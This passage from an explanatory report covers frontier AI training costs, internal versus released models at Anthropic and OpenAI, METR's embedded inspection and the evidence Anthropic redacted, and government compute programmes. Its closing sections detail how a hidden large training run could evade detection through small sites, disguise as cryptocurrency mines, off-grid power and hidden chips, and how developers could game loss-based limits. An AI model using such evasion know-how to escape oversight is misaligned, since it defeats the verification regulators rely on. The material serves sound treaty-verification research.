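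The article mostly uses a chip speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. For pretraining it assumes 15 to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. Across the full ranges, the cost would run from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Denain and Wu drew values at random 50,000 times to see how much the uncertainty affected the totals.

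They also allowed for the time between spending on a model and releasing it. For MiniMax, they compared the models released in 2025 with spending from a period one quarter earlier, October 2024 to September 2025. The last column of the table shows their percentages applied to the spending totals.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
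| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The low share does not seem to be limited to very large or American companies. IBM reports that pretraining took 16% of the compute for its Granite models, which is in the same range. But the exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video generators, because training one version could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo's training runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's spending total omits hardware it owned, so the true share for final runs may be below 12.3%.

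The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, but developers keep them busier during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from others which methods work. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its models. Z.ai does not fit, since the share it spends on experiments is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

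### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek published for V3 covers only the final training run. The company multiplied the chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of American developers.

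A fairer comparison is with the cost of another company's final run. Comparing R&D budgets would require DeepSeek's research spending, which the report does not give. If final runs took the same share of its R&D compute as at the three companies above, between 9.6 and 22.6%, the R&D compute behind V3 would have cost about $25–58 million at the same rental price. This estimate is rough because those shares cover everything a company released in a year and DeepSeek may have worked more efficiently. Even the upper figure is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, but OpenAI's total paid for many projects rather than one model.

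## What developers and inspectors have revealed about unreleased models

Chip counts and financial accounts can show how much compute a developer has, but not which models it has trained without releasing. Outsiders learn about those models mainly from the developers and the few inspectors they let in. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for four unreleased models between them. The evaluator METR had just spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

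### How far ahead internal models are

Developers can start using a new model while they train it further, test its safety and decide whether to release it to the public. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparation before it released GPT-4.

Anthropic's figures from December 2026 are more recent. The table shows each model's pretraining loss and its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as reported by 机器之心.

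| Model | Date in 2026 | Released by early December | AECI score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August | No | 175.8 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September | No | 181.8 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | By November | Yes | 179.4 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November | No | 186.3 | 0.225 |

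The August internal model was only slightly better than Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 overtook it a month later. But the September model still outscored everything Anthropic had released by early December. If the dates on the chart show when each model was ready to use, then for at least two months Anthropic had a better model than any it sold. The November model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2.

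dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, converted such gaps into time using Anthropic's recent growth rate of 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, a lead of 6.9 points equals about twelve weeks of progress, and the August model's lead over Fable 5.1 equalled about two weeks.

The gap can also close in one large step. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's chart, puts Mythos Preview's score at about 161 and Opus 4.6's at about 153. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Epoch AI and METR tested Mythos Preview before its release, according to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, but scores for public models did not show the jump until April. Fable 5 followed in June with the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview. If the two share a base model,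 it was at least two months old when Fable 5 came out.

A general index may understate the lead of a model that a developer built for its own purposes. Anthropic's August risk report described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. On AECI, a general index, it was 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it did much better than Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it did not need them.

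### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, before any of the models in the table existed. They asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected them to release them. The other six gave mixed answers. Some of them thought companies would differ, for example with Meta being more open than OpenAI.

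Protecting a competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, coming up in 12 interviews. Limited compute came up in ten, since chips that are serving customers cannot run research at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Security came up in six, including the risk that others would copy a public model's abilities by training on its answers.

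The main argument for releasing models was financial, and it also came up in ten interviews. Developers have to show investors that their revenue is growing, and a startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive when rivals are selling theirs. Researchers in seven interviews thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves.

The sample was small and probably not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers but only 25 took part, and many of those had already written about self-improving AI or been recommended by another participant. But 11 of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, so they knew the pressures involved.

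Both sides have been partly right so far. Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself but sold models only weeks or months behind its best. One participant described a compromise in which a company never releases its large base model but sells cheaper models it has trained to imitate it. This would look like an ordinary series of releases to outsiders.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses, including one for an unreleased model. The loss comes from a simple calculation. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next in a test text had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

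L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table converts some of OpenAI's figures in this way, assuming that the company used natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
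| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Losses began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

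Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their fit. Its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, an improvement that would take about ten weeks at the faster rate. That is close to the twelve weeks estimated for Anthropic's November model, although the two estimates come from different measures.

The decline may have been faster because OpenAI was catching up, rather than because AI was speeding up its research, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. OpenAI would then have had a backlog of untested improvements and plenty of new chips to use in several larger training runs in quick succession. If so, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out. gw does not claim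 to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

### Anthropic's curve and the problem of comparison

On 4 December, Kaplan responded with the losses of Anthropic's models. They start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, fall to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and reach 0.225 for the unreleased model of November 2026. Loss fell at a rate of about 0.018 a year between the first two, and about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the November model.

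That is an acceleration of about 2.4 times, though the calculation uses only the end points and includes an unreleased model. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference could be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, because a company that had not stalled would have had less to catch up on.

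The losses of Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) do not show which model is better at predicting text, because the companies used different test texts and some texts are much easier to predict than others. OpenAI tested on its own code, so a model trained on similar code would have an advantage.

A model's loss per token also depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. In a hypothetical example, two equally good models read the same passage, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities each assigns to its tokens add up to 200. One model splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 200/250, or 0.8, while the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its loss is 1.0.

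Such a change may even have affected comparisons within OpenAI's series. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published losses may not be adjusted for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, pretraining improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the curve shows, and the acceleration in 2026 was smaller than it appears.

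### What loss leaves out

Even if losses were perfectly comparable between models, they would cover only the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

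In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress does not show up in a model's loss. With the base model's loss held constant, the scores of reasoning models with downloadable weights on Epoch AI's index rose over time 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models, whose developers may spend more on reinforcement learning.

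The two measures also disagree about 2026, when OpenAI's loss shows a break that appears in neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If OpenAI mainly increased that gain before 2026 and mainly improved text prediction afterwards, benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis.

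Outsiders can therefore learn much less about OpenAI's unreleased model from its loss than they can about Anthropic's from AECI scores. There is no public capability score for the OpenAI model, and according to 机器之心, Anthropic does not have one either. The model could be slightly better than GPT-6.2 Astra or far better, depending on how OpenAI trained it after pretraining.

AECI has problems too. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks with a statistical method also used to compare exam candidates who sat different papers. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and only a few results connect them to public ones, so the *Epoch AI* entry warns against comparing AECI scores with those on Epoch AI's public index. Comparisons between companies are also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and Claude models in their best internal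 one.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Loss and test scores describe finished models, but not how a company made them. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed measures of how much research AI leads inside frontier developers, how people there oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. Figures on how companies divide their compute would greatly improve outside estimates of individual training runs. An inspector with access to internal data can study such questions without waiting for the company to publish.

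METR had already reviewed Anthropic's account of how AI affects the company's research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its questions had too few gradations, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

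Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next assessment, for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

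The main conclusion compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to check.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement | about 2 times the earlier rate | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
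| The same, with other reasonable methods | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80% | Substantially uncertain |

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because a company could speed up on well-specified tasks without improving as much at harder-to-grade work.

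METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. In April 2026 Anthropic calculated how much AECI growth had sped up, using two of its earlier models as alternative starting points. If the change began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier rate, but that figure depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR had seven more months of data, and its estimate of 1.9 is close to Anthropic's first figure. This is some reassurance that Mythos Preview was not a fluke, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's own index.

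### Whether AI caused the acceleration

If AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, the simplest interpretation is that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and that AI raised this to 2 times. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that began two years before METR's report, gives a reason to doubt the larger share for AI. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but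 it is not. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

The argument is plausible, and anyone can check it against public data. However, the rise from 130 to 140.5 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet suggests that Anthropic's older models had already gained a good deal from reinforcement learning, which would weaken the argument. METR also saw data on how Anthropic's staff use AI, which no public index contains.

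dprkay proposes a mixture, in which Mythos brought one large jump and progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations with much confidence, because the evidence that would help most is what Anthropic redacted.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the inspectors write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

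In return, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, and a redacted report would be much harder to judge without one.

But readers cannot reach their own conclusions. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers could reasonably accept METR's summary if the evidence all pointed the same way, but here the summary depends on the experts' judgement, and another team might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that even within METR, most but not all of the staff involved shared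 the central finding.

Anthropic redacted what would most help a competitor, which probably means details of compute, training methods and unreleased models. METR had reviewed data on training compute, so the inspection may well have produced better figures than any outside estimate, but the public did not get them.

Inspectors with access to private information can still correct a company's own account. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator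 pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two.

The difference mattered because a factor of 2 was Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

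### Terms for embedded evaluators

Two weeks before METR finished its assessment, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

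Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. The announcement names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, along with material that could help malicious actors. Anthropic intends evaluators to see such information and share their evidence and conclusions without publishing all of it, so an evaluator could learn the training compute of Anthropic's unreleased models but be unable to publish the figures.

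OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Its November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI has brought in more organisations, which should make it less dependent on one team's judgement. Anthropic gives METR access closer to an employee's, so METR is more likely to notice something nobody thought to include in the scope. Delays matter most for unreleased models, because a finding about a model's lead over public ones can be out of date within weeks. Both companies can still decide which numbers to publish.

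Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, so they have to rely on the evaluators' competence and on agreement between different teams.

### What selective release does to the evidence

Companies that publish figures voluntarily choose which ones to release and when. OpenAI released its losses to support a proposal that developers set common limits based on loss. Anthropic released its own while arguing that loss would be a poor basis for such limits, and its capability scores supported that argument. Neither company is likely to have fabricated its figures, since inspectors and former employees could expose it. But each needed to publish only the figures that supported its position, and neither disclosed the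 training compute of an unreleased model. Anthropic came closest when it stated that most of its 2026 releases took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Losses are also hard to verify. Nobody outside OpenAI has its private code, so nobody else can repeat the test. A developer now has little reason to overstate its loss, but Kaplan warns that this would change if limits were based on loss. A developer could then raise the figure by changing how it ends pretraining or by testing on text that differs in format from its training data. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, because customers pay for what the finished model can do. It would lose more by lowering a capability score, since it would have to weaken its product or lie about the result.

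Other companies' silence also limits the evidence. In late November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other frontier developer to publish their losses, and Anthropic did so within a week. There is no comparable curve for Google, whose AI laboratory probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anyone judging the gap between internal and public models from the two published curves alone would have to assume that Google's gap is similar.

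Anthropic's curve may also show how quickly a company can change its mind about what is too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and had no inside information, as strongly suspecting that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's losses. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld those figures on 5 November because they could help its rivals, then published them itself 29 days later.

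## What is known about government programmes

Governments buy companies' large AI models for secret work, pay for computing hardware, train their own models, and test companies' models before release. A contract to use a company's model on a secret network is not evidence that the government is training a rival model, and a public supercomputer may never be used to train a large language model. The United States and China have both published a fair amount about their purchases and hardware. The best-documented models from state bodies and state-owned companies took about 10^25 FLOP or less to train, at most about a tenth of the 10^26 step. Since August 2026 the US government has also had an unpublished framework for reviewing companies' frontier models.

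### Company models on secret networks

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the agreement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, states that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence operations. That figure may not be money the Pentagon paid, because it is so close to the maximum for a single agreement.

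Developers sometimes adapt their models for government work. Anthropic announced its "Claude Gov" models in June 2025 and limited them to people who work in classified environments. Outsiders cannot test such models, but adapting an existing model usually takes far less compute than training the original.

The public can often learn which company has a government contract, but not how much the government uses that company's models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Pentagon has since fought in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

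Cloud companies provide much of the hardware for secret work. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2026. That is about two-thirds of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The plan covers civilian agencies as well as top-secret customers, so only part of the new capacity will serve secret work.

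China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes records of many of its smaller purchases. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in records from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent $1.6–2.7 billion a year on AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. "AI" in these studies includes drones and image recognition, so the totals are a poor guide to spending on language models.

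Some PLA tenders from 2025 mention DeepSeek, according to Reuters. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a military unit can run the model on its own computers without a contract with the developer. Contract records may therefore omit much of the PLA's use of language models.

### Publicly funded hardware

The largest public American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He directed the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with commercial cloud services, and to train AI models for science on the combined platform. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and more than $320 million in related investments. Congress had set aside $150 million in July to prepare the department's data and start work on scientific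 models.

The department's hardware matters more than these sums suggest. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days.

El Capitan, a classified machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, could already perform 10^26 operations in a little over two months if it reached 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for a machine designed for physics simulations. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Its stated purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, and the laboratory would have to put that work aside during that time.

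China's main public programme for computing infrastructure, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", has promoted data-centre hubs since 2022. Many of the hubs are in inland regions with cheap electricity. Officials put direct investment in them at more than 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024. A state-backed AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Companies also use the hubs, and the fund invests in companies, so neither figure measures how much compute the state itself uses.

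Companies own most of the known AI supercomputing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. El Capitan, the leading government machine, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. But the dataset includes only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power and would not include secret machines.

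*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a newer Epoch AI count to study hidden data centres. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to known companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If governments own none of the chips traced to known companies, they own at most 22% of the total. They may use more, because they can also rent chips.

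### Models that states have trained

Rahman and colleagues found only two large models from government institutions in 2024. Epoch AI's later list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP contains none from a government agency, but includes one from Aramco, which the Saudi state controls. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula to four models whose developers published both the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D).

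| Model | Developer | Link to the state | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government institute | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Metabrain (2024) | Aramco | State-controlled company | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | China Telecom | State-owned company | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Public funding | 6.3 × 10^24 |

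Even Metabrain took only about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out a year earlier. But all four developers wanted attention for their models, whereas a military or intelligence agency would have no reason to publish a parameter count. These figures therefore give little idea of what such an agency might train.

### What a hidden run would need

The number of chips required for a run is the training compute divided by the work one chip does in the time available. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations:

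10^26 / (3.4 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 29,000 H100s would need about 38 megawatts, or somewhat more than 40 with cooling.

Newer hardware lowers these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, compared with 1.3 for the H100. Using 8-bit numbers can double the speed again, though the practical gain is smaller because some calculations need higher precision. The last row also assumes that better algorithms produce the same model with a third of the compute.

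| Method, 100 days at 40% utilisation | Chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 13,000 | 23 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 12 MW |
| B200, 8-bit, with a third of the compute | 2,100 | 4 MW |

A government could also use fewer chips for longer. Over 300 days, the H100 run would need fewer than 10,000 chips and about 13 megawatts, but the finished model might be well behind the frontier.

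These figures leave out the compute used for research, which is probably more than the final run uses. Denain and Wu studied how three companies divided their spending. If a secret programme divided its compute in the same proportions, it would need 29,000 H100s for 14 to 34 months instead of 100 days. A government that copied published methods, or obtained a company's methods by law or theft, could skip many of the research experiments.

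A government programme could also skip pretraining by starting with DeepSeek's downloadable weights or a model supplied by a contractor. It would then need compute only for further training, so a search for sites large enough for a 10^26 FLOP run could miss it.

### Whether anyone would notice

Most research on hidden AI projects is about how the parties to a treaty could catch each other cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for such treaties. They concluded that inspectors could monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory, since few companies can make them. The hardest part is finding chips that a country already has and does not declare.

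Their analysis of satellite images depends mainly on cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

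Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites above 10 megawatts if nobody tried to hide them. The 10-megawatt threshold comes largely from a test of one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may have much better methods.

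By this standard, a satellite would probably reveal an undisguised site with 29,000 H100s. The 4-megawatt site in the last row of the earlier table could escape notice. With 8-bit arithmetic and no improvement in algorithms, 5,400 B200s running for 120 days would also draw just under 10 megawatts.

The larger sites are also uncertain because they may be deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The H100 run falls within that range.

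Researchers disagree about the best place to hide a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres or other well-hidden sites with strong security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found an underwater site technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Building and maintaining such a site requires a conspicuous marine operation. Repairs would be easier in a mine or excavated cavity, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building, because lorries and staff arriving there would look normal. However, the building might be easier to detect once it was running.

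Estimates also differ on how easily electricity use would reveal a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising, because the chips give off so much heat, and also suggests monitoring energy use. A data centre's steady demand is distinguishable from an office building's, which falls at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the country, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A government could disguise a 40-megawatt AI site as a cryptocurrency mine, or power it off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state may be able to generate the power covertly.

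Chip records would help less than the high share of traced chips suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing. The H100 run would need about 3% of that number. Records of a first buyer can also be misleading if the chips later go to someone else. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang claimed not to have known about the diversion. Customs data and the suppliers of transformers and cooling equipment could provide further clues.

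People may be the weakest point in a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks, as a highly feasible method that could be ready in less than a year. Rivals can also watch for researchers who change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and inferred, correctly, that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar change would be harder to notice in AI, because researchers at the leading companies already publish little about their best methods. Smaller projects also have fewer people who could talk.

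These methods all look for a site whose existence or contents someone wants to hide, but a government may not need one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country could hide chips at a declared data centre, in a secret room or among the reported machines. A government that has signed no treaty can more simply train a model in a classified facility that everyone knows about and say nothing about the work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, has a well-known data centre in Utah that journalists have long reported to have 65 megawatts of power. Satellite photographs of its roof cannot show which programs run inside.

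Foreign intelligence agencies might still find out, and they would have little reason to tell the public.

### The American review of frontier models

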